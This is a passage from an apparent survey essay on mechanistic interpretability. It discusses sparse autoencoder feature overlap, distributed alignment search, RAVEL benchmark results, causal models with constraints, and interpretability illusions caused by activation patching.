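Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector, E is the average over z, and q is the mean squared cosine between two different features, which measures the dictionary's coherence. The first term is the model's error before any intervention. The second comes from the intervention and grows with the square of its size.

The proof starts from the difference between the two lists of scores after the intervention, which is A(DᵀD − I)(z + δe_j), where e_j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. Column j of DᵀD − I contains the cosines between feature j and every other feature, and the sum of their squares averages (n − 1)q. The distance between two lists of probabilities is at most half the distance between their scores, which gives a factor of ¼ after squaring. Separating the z and δ terms doubles this factor to ½.

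If K features are active at random, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the baseline depends on q as well:

mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² · (n − 1)q · (Kσ² + δ²)

Reducing the overlap between features then lowers both terms. But by the Welch bound, (n − 1)q is at least n/m − 1, which is about 27 for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions.

The bound is also very loose. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2. With directions of length one and the coefficient of 200 that Miller and colleagues used in their experiment, the second term is at least 550,000‖A‖², so the bound is uninformative unless ‖A‖ is below 0.002. The theorem leaves out the nonlinear step that removes much of the interference in a real encoder. It gives a reason to expect that less overlap will help, but it doesn't show how much.

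Miller and colleagues checked the direction of the effect numerically with 12 features in 8 dimensions. They compared dictionaries with overlap q of 0.855, 0.138 and 0.071 (the minimum possible is 0.045). The mismatch was smaller in dictionaries with less overlap, though it was well below the bound.

### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

For their main experiment, Miller and colleagues took an existing dictionary of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on maths problems. They added to the reconstruction error a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared inner products between features. Using every pair would have taken too much computation, so they calculated the penalty at each step from 1,024 features drawn at random.

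They then froze the feature directions, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 and retrained the language model around it with low-rank adjustments to the model's weights. They did not add the reconstruction error back, so everything that passes from layer 13 to layer 14 goes through the dictionary. They did all this with λ set to 0, 10^−6, 10^−5 and 10^−4. The version with no penalty was retrained in the same way, so differences between the versions should come from the penalty.

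Stronger penalties produced less overlap. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, did not change significantly.

To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that each represent a man's first name, and chose 30 problems about a man. In one, Mike writes letters to two friends and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. Wherever the feature for "Mike" was active, they set it to zero and added the feature for another name, such as "Paul". The 12 original names, 11 replacements for each and 30 problems gave 3,960 swaps.

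The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest one. It appeared more often with each increase in the penalty, and no penalty changed the accuracy of the answers significantly. (The published list gives wrong answers for two of the 30 problems, including 350 gallons of root beer per person where the right answer is 2. This lowers the measured accuracy of all four versions.)

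Two other measures compare each answer with the one the model gives without a swap. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of active dictionary features differs between the two answers. A cleaner intervention should give higher recall and lower divergence, although even a perfect swap changes the name.

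| Measure | No penalty | λ = 10^−6 | λ = 10^−5 | λ = 10^−4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |

The 95% intervals reach at most 0.008 either side of the recall figures and 0.004 either side of the divergences.

The strongest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but the two weaker ones gave worse results on both measures. If overlap were the main cause of spillover, reducing it moderately should have helped somewhat. Miller and colleagues accept that the results for the weaker penalties are inconclusive.

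They repeated the experiment with five animals and five places. The new animal appeared about as often with the strongest penalty as without one (93.4% against 90.6%), but accuracy was higher with the penalty (72.5% against 62.8%). The new place seldom appeared under any penalty, because a solution rarely needs to mention where the story happens. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta with a dictionary of 14,336 directions, stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often. The two strongest also removed the old name more reliably.

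The dictionary with the strongest penalty used only about two-thirds as many features as the one with no penalty. Some of the reduction in overlap may therefore have come from abandoning features rather than separating them.

When Miller and colleagues replaced "Mike" with a feature that is active on text about aquariums and fish tanks, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem correctly. No one would have predicted a superhero's name from the feature's label. They present this as a sign that the model fits the new concept to its context. It also shows that a feature's effect can depend heavily on its surroundings.

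### What the name swaps can establish

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the name is not a cause of the final answer, so steady accuracy shows only that the swap did not disrupt the calculation. A harder test would change a feature that the answer depends on, such as a quantity or an operation, and check whether the model gives the correct new answer while everything else stays the same.

The retrained network is also a version of Gemma 2 2B that researchers have adapted to one kind of problem and one dictionary, so a causal graph over its features describes that version rather than the original. Cartwright could compare this to redesigning the toaster so that the lever and the rack move separately, which reveals little about how the original toaster works. This would not matter to a developer who intends to use the retrained model, but someone who wants to explain the original model's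 behaviour still needs variables that suit the original.

### Less overlap without retraining the network

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) penalised overlap to prevent two common faults in dictionaries, leaving the language model unchanged. To keep the number of active features low, an autoencoder may learn one feature for "red square" instead of separate features for "red" and "square" (composition). It may also let a narrow feature take over part of a broad one (absorption), so that a feature for words beginning with E stays off for "elephant". Both faults make features poor causal variables. Switching on "red square" changes two properties at once, and switching off "begins with E" does nothing to "elephant".

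Korznikov and colleagues use a penalty that targets close neighbours. At each training step, they divide the dictionary at random into eight groups, find each feature's largest cosine with another feature in its group, and penalise the average of the squares of these cosines. A penalty on the sum of all squared cosines would hardly change if a feature had ten close neighbours among 65,536.

With about 70 active features per token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour from 0.354 to 0.112. Random directions would give about 0.09, so little further improvement is possible. The absorption score fell from 0.220 to 0.095, and the dictionary still explained 83.6% of the variance, down from 84.3%. Results in Llama 3 8B were similar.

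Interference depends on readout weights as well as feature directions, so a penalty on the directions alone misses part of it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the interference term, w_k · f_j, directly, using the encoder's weights as w_k. The idea comes from Park and colleagues' work on causally separable concepts. The penalty covers only the broadest features in a hierarchy, and it cannot make every product zero if those features outnumber the dimensions.

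*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) drops the aim of making all features perpendicular. Its encoder selects one feature at a time, subtracts it from the activation and selects the next from the remainder. That remainder is perpendicular to the feature just subtracted, but directions across the whole dictionary can overlap heavily. This suits features that form a hierarchy, but a feature's coefficient then depends on which features the encoder has already selected. A researcher who changes one feature and encodes the result again may get a different set of features.

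### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a causal graph and searches for a part of the activation that behaves like one of the graph's variables. A researcher can therefore test a particular graph without a dictionary of everything the network represents. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes the procedure.

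The researcher runs the network on a base input, which gives an activation x, and on a second input, which gives x′. She picks k perpendicular directions of length one and makes them the columns of a matrix R. She then replaces only the part of x that lies in the subspace spanned by those directions:

x + RRᵀ(x′ − x)

The network finishes its computation from this new activation. The researcher makes the same change in the causal graph, setting the variable to the value it has on the second input, and compares the graph's output with the network's. At first the directions are random and the outputs seldom match. Training adjusts R, with the network's weights frozen, to make the outputs match as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which they match.

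*MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes an example from addition. The base input is 17 + 25 and the second input is 30 + 47. The causal graph has a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 in the first sum because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and 0 in the second. Setting it to 0 in the first sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. If replacing a subspace of the activation with its value from the second input also makes the network answer 32, that is evidence that the subspace encodes the variable.

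Perpendicular subspaces meet the geometric part of independent settability because writing into one doesn't change the contents of the others, so the researcher can set any combination of values. Grant and colleagues achieve this for a whole graph by learning one invertible transformation of the activation and giving each variable its own block of the new coordinates. A leftover block holds the information that isn't in the graph. If the researcher learns each subspace separately, as is common, the subspaces for two variables may not be perpendicular.

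But this method allows far fewer variables, since their dimensions have to fit within the activation. In one of its best results, each subspace took up 4% of the activation's dimensions, which leaves room for at most 25 such variables.

Perpendicular subspaces also do not make the combinations natural. DAS is a form of patching, so some of the results will be new to the network unless the natural activations have factorized support. Grant and colleagues found, for a version of DAS, that the difference between patched and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations. Patching a subspace can even produce the predicted answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

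A variable can also score highly without being informative. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and searched each layer for 256-dimensional subspaces. They could set each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the sum of the first two numbers matched the network's behaviour on some inputs but not on others. The total scored perfectly at every layer, but only because a subspace that size could carry everything the answer depended on. A graph that contains only the total explains almost nothing about how the network adds. Because the variables that can be set change from layer to layer, a graph that suits one layer may fail at the next.

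### Changing one attribute of a city

Several benchmarks test whether an experimenter can change one attribute without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) includes thousands of entities with known attributes, among them 3,552 cities with their country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. In a typical test, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" and the experimenter replaces the "continent" variable with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia, but with the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

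The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average. Huang and colleagues generally use examples that the model answers correctly, so changing nothing would score about 50%, with a perfect isolation score and a cause score near zero.

In Llama 2 7B, tested on entities absent from the training data, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, slightly worse than making no intervention. DAS scored 56.5%. When Huang and colleagues also trained DAS to leave the other attributes unchanged, it scored 60.1%. This version scored 65.6% on new sentences about entities that were in the training data.

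This comparison put the dictionary at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose its features by how well they predicted an attribute, but trained DAS directly on the effects of interventions. The autoencoder's reconstruction error could also change the model's answers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using interventions to learn which dictionary features to replace. They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and applied the same selection method to the individual coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons.

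Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the benchmark's results for cities. These are the percentages of interventions that produced the predicted answer at each method's best layer:

| What the experimenter replaces | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
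| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected dictionary features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS subspace, trained with a nonlinear step | – | – | – | 89 | 79 | 79 |

DAS beat dictionary features in every column. The dictionary features were at best one point ahead of single neurons, and in Llama they were well behind them. For country in Gemma and language in Llama, they did no better than replacing the whole activation, which does not isolate the variable. For the carrying variable in addition, however, dictionary features scored 44% in Gemma and DAS only 35%, while in Llama DAS led with 65% to their 55%.

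The last row comes from a team that added a nonlinear function to DAS during training. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods can be flexible enough to find a variable that the network does not contain. The high scores therefore need further checks before they count as evidence about the network's own variables. Ordinary DAS is less flexible, but it also learns from labelled examples of what the researcher hopes to find.

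Better dictionaries might close the gap, but two new training penalties have not raised scores on an adapted version of RAVEL. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adapts RAVEL by learning which coefficients to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. On this test, the OrtSAE dictionary of Korznikov and colleagues did no better than an ordinary one, even though its features were about three times closer to perpendicular by the nearest-neighbour measure. *C²R* (2026) used a different penalty, which reduced absorption more than OrtSAE's did, but its RAVEL score was only comparable to an ordinary dictionary's.

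These results count against the idea that overlapping directions are the main obstacle to isolation. This may be because some features combine several attributes. A feature for "Paris" also represents the country, continent and language, and making it perpendicular to the feature for "Tokyo" does not separate those attributes. Miller and colleagues got better results by reducing overlap, but they also retrained the network, and their test swapped whole names rather than trying to separate the attributes of one entity.

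The number of active features may matter more. *AdaptiveK* (2025) adjusts that number to the complexity of the input. On RAVEL, it has a cause score of about 0.6, roughly double that of other dictionaries of similar sparsity, and an isolation score of 0.65. This is a large improvement, but it is a single result.

Some pairs of attributes are hard to separate with any method tried. In Llama 2 7B, intervening on the DAS subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training against such side effects largely separated continent from time zone, but it did not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues found the same pairs hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried. Country and language are closely linked in the world, so training may never have required the network to represent them separately. Latitude and longitude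 are much less correlated, which suggests that their link comes from how the network stores or reads the numbers. If the network itself links two attributes, replacing the dictionary will not separate them, and a causal model with a separate variable for each will predict combinations that the experimenter cannot produce.

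## The case for restricting the causal model to possible combinations

If a network links two attributes, a modeller can keep a variable for each and include the link in the causal model. The model then specifies which combinations of values are possible and makes no predictions about the rest. On this view, features in superposition can remain variables in a causal graph even if nobody can set them independently, as long as the model accurately specifies which values can occur together.

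### Causal models with constraints

In a standard causal model, an intervention can set every variable at once to any value in its range. The model therefore cannot contain variables that are related by logic or arithmetic. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of total cholesterol, treated as the sum of LDL and HDL. An intervention could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though the sum is 190. Making the sum one of the model's equations doesn't help, because an intervention on the total would replace that equation with a constant. The same problem arises for a weight in pounds and in kilograms, or for the temperature of a gas and the velocities of its molecules.

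They add a third component to the model, a set C of permitted states. After an intervention, the possible outcomes are the states in C that satisfy the remaining equations. Interventions change equations but never C. A variable no longer needs its own equation, because the constraints may determine it.

Suppose someone combines two models of heatstroke, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. The weather determines the Celsius variable, the constraint F = 1.8C + 32 determines the Fahrenheit variable, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or above. On a 35°C day, an intervention sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104. The Celsius equation still gives 35, and no permitted state contains both values. Because the intervention has no permitted outcome, any statement about what must happen after it is automatically true, including "the patient stays well".

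Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that *disconnects* a variable, deleting its equation without replacing it with a constant. When Celsius is disconnected, the constraint sets it to 40°C and the patient gets heatstroke. In general, disconnecting a variable amounts to trying every value in its range and keeping those that fit the constraints.

When several variables could change to allow an intervention, the choice of which to disconnect determines what the intervention is. For example, we can give a point in the plane a new horizontal coordinate by sliding it sideways, which keeps its height, or by moving it along the line through the point and the origin, which keeps its angle. We can also rotate it about the origin, which keeps its distance from the origin, but only if the new coordinate is no larger in absolute value than that distance.

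### Three readouts that sum to zero

The three feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane are a simple test case. Each readout's equation gives it the value that the current input produces, and C contains every triple of readouts that sums to zero. Suppose the input has features 1 and 2 on, so the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A researcher wants to set the value of readout 1 to 2.

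| Disconnected | Kept as before | Resulting readouts | Activation | Features with a readout above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Readouts 2 and 3 | No solution | – | – |
| Readout 3 | Readout 2 | 2, 0.5, −2.5 | (2, 1.73) | 1 and 2 |
| Readout 2 | Readout 3 | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Readouts 2 and 3 | Nothing | 2, then any two that sum to −2 | (2, anything) | 1, perhaps with 2 or 3 |
| Readouts 2 and 3 | Their difference | 2, −0.25, −1.75 | (2, 0.87) | 1 |

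"Set readout 1 to 2" now has a definite result once the researcher decides what else to hold fixed. Feature 2 stays on if she holds readout 2 fixed and turns off if she holds readout 3 fixed. The last row holds the difference between readouts 2 and 3 fixed, which requires an extra variable. This is ordinary steering, which here adds 1.5 units of feature 1's direction, so a researcher who steers makes this choice even if she doesn't state it. The three readouts cannot all equal 1, so the model makes no prediction for that setting.

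In the large dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, setting one linear readout means disconnecting at least 63,232 others, and the constraint does not determine which ones to disconnect.

The constraint also leaves some arrows undetermined. Suppose a later layer computes an output Y that equals readout 1. Since the readouts sum to zero, Y also equals minus the sum of readouts 2 and 3 in every permitted state. The first equation gives a graph with one arrow, from feature 1 to Y, and the second gives a graph with arrows to Y from features 2 and 3 only. No intervention on the activation can distinguish the two graphs. Beckers and colleagues note the same freedom in their example of body weight, where the equation for pounds can include kilograms or omit them. This is harmless for pounds and kilograms because they measure one quantity, but the three features are supposed to be different properties, and the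 graph is meant to show which of them affects the output.

Constraints work better for the circle of weekdays, where the squares of the two coordinates must sum to 1. Starting from Monday at (1, 0), a modeller sets the first coordinate to −0.22, its value for Wednesday, and disconnects the second. The instruction is ambiguous because Wednesday and Saturday both fit, but either result is a day. The constraint describes what the network normally does, though other pairs of coordinates are mathematically possible.

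### Allowed interventions in causal abstraction

Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one, uses a similar restriction. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attach to each model a list of the interventions it covers. In their example, a room has two light bulbs. Nobody can reach the switch, but someone can remove the bulbs. The list therefore contains four interventions: do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. The model need not be right about turning a bulb on, because that intervention is not on the list.

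A high-level model is an *exact transformation* of a low-level one if, for every listed intervention on the low-level model, translating the outcome into high-level terms gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model. For a feature graph, the network is the low-level model and an encoder does the translating.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the idea with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the voters in each group respond alike to two advertisements. A high-level model that keeps only the group totals and the winner correctly predicts the effect of running either advertisement, but changing one voter's mind has no clear counterpart in that model. The list of allowed interventions therefore includes only the advertisements.

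Beckers and Halpern also show that when the list of interventions is short, models with different causal structures can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose X_1 determines X_2 in one model, and the two are unconnected in another. If the list for the second model contains only interventions that give both variables the same value, these match the first model's interventions on X_1 alone. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has an arrow. Even two completely unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if the only listed intervention is to do nothing and the background conditions never vary.

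Their remedy is to derive the matching between interventions from the translation between states, so the modeller cannot choose it freely. A low-level intervention counts as setting some high-level variables only if it fixes those variables and leaves the others free to take any of their values. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) likewise uses lists to keep only the interventions that have a high-level counterpart. In a *strong* abstraction, every conceivable high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart.

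One of their examples is very close to superposition. Each pixel in a 100 by 100 grid is black or white, and the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. If the upper half is entirely black, for example, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. No intervention therefore sets one count and leaves the other completely free, and the only allowed interventions set both together. The high-level model is an abstraction of the grid, but not a strong one. Replacing the two counts with a single count for the whole region they cover makes the abstraction strong, but the model then no longer distinguishes the upper half from the left.

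The same is true of three readouts that sum to zero, because fixing one of them limits the other two. Only interventions that set all three together qualify. The modeller must also use the set C to exclude triples that don't sum to zero from the model's states.

Another of their examples resembles a neuron that several features share. The low-level variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone changes both energies, by amounts that depend on the velocity and height, so it doesn't correspond to any single high-level intervention. The high-level model is still a good abstraction if the list of allowed interventions requires mass, velocity and height to be set together. Similarly, a feature graph may accurately describe the effects of changing whole activations even though it doesn't predict the effect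 of deleting a single neuron.

Geiger and colleagues build on these definitions in their work on neural networks. In practice, distributed alignment search tests a graph on a restricted list of interventions, because it copies values into a subspace only from activations that real inputs produce. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to interventions that leave a variable connected to its causes, such as steering by addition. These interventions can therefore go on the list too.

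### The exclusion argument

A similar problem arises in the debate over mental causes. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner considers a decision M, the brain process P that M depends on, and the action A that follows. He assumes that M and P are distinct, that M cannot change unless P changes, and that P causes A by a route that does not pass through M. Woodward's 2003 definition requires an intervention on M to leave P unchanged. The second assumption makes this impossible, so M does not cause A under that definition.

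Removing P from the model doesn't make an intervention on M possible, because the definition of an intervention covers all of A's causes, whether or not the model includes them. Baumgartner considers relaxing the definition so that only causes in the model count, but ordinary correlations would then count as causation. If a factor outside the model affected both X and Y, anything that changed X through that factor would count as an intervention on X, and X would appear to cause Y.

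The argument would also rule out features as causes if testing a feature required every neuron to stay fixed. A feature's readout is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, or neurons, so it cannot change unless at least one neuron does. Later layers compute their values from the neurons, so they would not change either.

Woodward replied in 2011 that the test should hold fixed any variable that stands in "ordinary causal or correlational relations" to the supposed cause or effect, but not the physical basis of either. Scientists already work this way. They can't change whether a patient takes a drug while keeping the chemistry of what the patient swallows the same, and they don't conclude from this that the drug is useless. Woodward adds in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes its physical basis at the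 same time, in a way that fits the new value, so the basis is not a confounder.

Weslake reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that a variable is a potential confounder only if someone could manipulate it separately from the variable under test. The brain process that fixes a decision cannot be manipulated separately from the decision, so the two belong in separate models, and the process does not confound interventions on the decision.

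One of Baumgartner's two objections to Woodward's reply is that a drug's visible properties reduce to its chemistry, whereas the philosophers who want to use the reply hold that mental properties do not reduce to physical ones. If they are right, a decision and its physical basis might have separate effects, and a careful experimenter would want to control for one while testing the other. This objection has little force against features, because nobody thinks that a weighted sum of neurons has effects beyond those of the neurons.

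Baumgartner's other objection is that no experiment can distinguish a graph with an arrow from M to A's physical causes from one without it. Such an experiment would have to change M while holding P fixed, which is impossible. Woodward answers that two graphs with the same consequences for every possible manipulation describe the same causal structure, so the choice between them is about how best to represent it. Baumgartner points out that one could equally adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would remove the arrow from M. For a feature and its neurons, either convention is acceptable as long as the researcher states it.

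### Whether the reply covers overlapping features

Woodward's reply works for a feature and the complete set of neurons that fixes its readout, but not automatically for a subset of them. Weslake discusses a mental state that depends on two physical variables together, where the first is enough to produce the effect. If an experimenter holds the first fixed and changes the mental state through the second, the effect does not change. The mental state is therefore not a cause in that model, though Weslake notes that it might still count as one in another model. Similarly, if a later layer reads only half of the neurons that contribute to a feature's readout, changing the readout through the other half does not affect that layer. An experimenter will find this out only by holding the first half fixed.

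Two overlapping features are a different case, because neither is the basis of the other. In the earlier example with directions 60 degrees apart, the activation (2, −1.15) gives feature 1 a readout of 2 and feature 2 a readout of 0. An experimenter can therefore change one feature while holding the other fixed, and Woodward's original definition requires her to do so. If she steers feature 1 and lets feature 2 move, feature 2 is an ordinary confounder, and the reply does not justify leaving it uncontrolled.

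The hard case is a set with more readouts than dimensions. If three readouts sum to zero, any two determine the third. Readouts 2 and 3 together then look like a basis for readout 1, but each readout is equally part of a basis for the others. An experimenter who may ignore a feature's basis may therefore ignore every other feature in every test.

This would produce false arrows. Suppose an output Y depends only on readout 2. Adding two units of feature 1's direction lowers readout 2 by 1, so Y changes. If the experimenter need not hold readout 2 fixed, she will conclude that feature 1 causes Y. But she can raise readout 1 while holding readout 2 fixed and letting readout 3 fall. Y then stays the same, which shows that feature 1 does not cause Y. No such experiment is possible with a brain process and a decision, so it was reasonable to ignore the process.

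The exemption therefore applies only to variables at different levels. A readout depends on the neurons, which the network computes with. Features 1, 2 and 3, however, are all at the same level, and the graph is supposed to separate their effects. A modeller who adds a constraint among them correctly describes the limits on her experiments, but she still has to decide which features to hold fixed in each experiment.

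### What the restriction costs

A graph with fewer permitted interventions has fewer testable implications. In the earlier graph of 50 on/off variables, a missing arrow meant that one variable had no direct effect on another under any of the roughly 280 trillion settings of the other 48. If the model permits at most three of those 48 to be on at once, the missing arrow applies to only 18,473 settings. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't cover an experiment that switches on ten of the 48.

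The modeller also has to justify the restriction. Beckers and Halpern describe the list of allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", which leaves the reason to the modeller. A researcher who drew up the list after seeing her results could remove every intervention on which the graph failed. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues more generally that causal claims are relative to a model, so the choice of model needs a justification.

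Deriving the list of allowed interventions from the translation between states limits the freedom to choose that list, but may not be enough. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), an abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense can turn a model that is valid for interventions into one that is not. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the list by considering all interventions, but for features in superposition, these include setting the features to impossible combinations.

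The restriction is easiest to justify when it follows from arithmetic, as with readouts that must sum to zero. It then rules out no possible experiment, because no activation can have the excluded states. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a future version could also permit states within a small distance of C. This would suit constraints that hold only approximately, for example if days lie close to a circle but not exactly on it.

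Excluding every combination that ordinary text does not produce is harder to justify. Researchers could follow this rule, since some methods keep altered activations close to natural ones, but it would rule out some experiments that reveal how the network works. Suppose "Texas" is always on when "Dallas" is. One network might output "Austin" only when "Texas" is on, while another also has a direct route from "Dallas" and outputs "Austin" when either is on. Their outputs differ only when "Dallas" is on and "Texas" is off, which never happens on ordinary text. If the causal model excludes that combination, no permitted intervention on the two features can show whether the graph needs an arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin".

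## What forced feature combinations reveal about a network

A researcher can tell the two Dallas networks apart by forcing "Dallas" on and "Texas" off. Critics of such experiments argue that the network's response may come from parts that do nothing on ordinary inputs. Defenders reply that the response still depends on the network's own weights, so it is evidence about how the network works.

Whether a forced activation is good evidence depends on the claim. It always shows how the network responds to that activation, and it can show that a researcher can control the output. A stronger claim is that the network uses the same mechanism on ordinary inputs. The Dallas experiment can support this claim if the direct route from "Dallas" also carries a signal on ordinary text, where "Texas" duplicates its effect. It cannot if the response comes from a unit that fires only when "Dallas" is on and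 "Texas" is off.

### How far interventions move activations

Methods other than distributed alignment search (DAS) also produce unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues found this in Llama 3 8B when they added the difference between two average activations (mean-difference patching), and even when they only passed activations through a sparse autoencoder without changing a coefficient. They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the points in one set to turn it into the other. For each method, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples.

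These experiments show that the methods produce internal states outside the natural distribution, but not that conclusions drawn from the methods are wrong. The shifts can be large in practice. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* multiply feature values by up to 15.

Networks also seem to react differently to forced combinations of dictionary features than to natural activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares natural activations with artificial ones built from dictionary features by pushing each towards a random activation. Natural activations sit on a plateau, where small pushes have little effect. The plateaus were least pronounced around activations built as a "bag" of features. Adding some structure among the features made the plateaus more pronounced, but still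 less so than the natural ones. A network that tolerates small disturbances on ordinary inputs may therefore tolerate them less well when a researcher forces a combination of features.

### Harmless shifts

Some shifts away from the natural distribution don't affect later layers. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and a shift v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation: a shift is behaviourally null for a set of activations if adding it to any of them doesn't change the result.

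They also describe a case with two variables, a and b, that vary together. The rest of the network responds only to the sign of b. Suppose b is 1 whenever a is low and 3 whenever a is high. Copying b from an input where a is low into one where a is high produces a combination that never happens naturally, a high a with b equal to 1. But b is still positive, so the output does not change. The new combination does not undermine the claim that the researcher has found the directions the network uses.

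Grant and colleagues judge a shift's harm relative to a claim, because a shift that is harmless for one claim can mislead for another. For example, if two inputs have weights of 1 and −1, adding 1 to both changes each weighted term but not their sum, so it affects claims about either term but not claims about the sum. They call a shift *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences behaviour under the intervention.

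### The right answer through the wrong unit

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It takes four numbers and has three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h_2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to a B activation to turn it into an A.

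| Activation | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
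| Either patched case, projected | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch works in both cases, but in case 1 it works only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. In case 2 it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of its natural A activations. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as equal successes. Both support the claim that adding the vector makes the network answer A, but case 1 gives no support to the claim that the network normally recognises A this way.

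The last row projects the patched activations onto the line between the two natural A activations, and the score falls to zero. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural shift caused the original effect. The projection is a poor test here because it produces the average of the two A activations, which the network does not classify as A. It also removes the effect in case 2, where unit 3 was not involved. Checking which units fire distinguishes the two cases more reliably.

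A pernicious shift can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. On natural activations, the network answers C only when the signal exceeds 1.25. After the patch in case 1, unit 3 also contributes to C, so a signal above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weak signals would see the expected answer every time. Ruling out such *dormant behavioural changes* would require testing every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and testing it in varied contexts.

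### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already argued about whether this happens in real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a direction appears to change a variable but actually activates a dormant pathway. Their toy network copies its input x into two of three hidden units and then computes

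output = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3, with h = (x, 0, x)

The signal passes through h_3. The output does not depend on h_1, and h_2 is zero for every input. Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches from an input of 5 along the direction midway between h_1 and h_2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should give this output, but h_3 has not changed. The variation in h_1, which normally has no effect on the output, has made h_2 nonzero.

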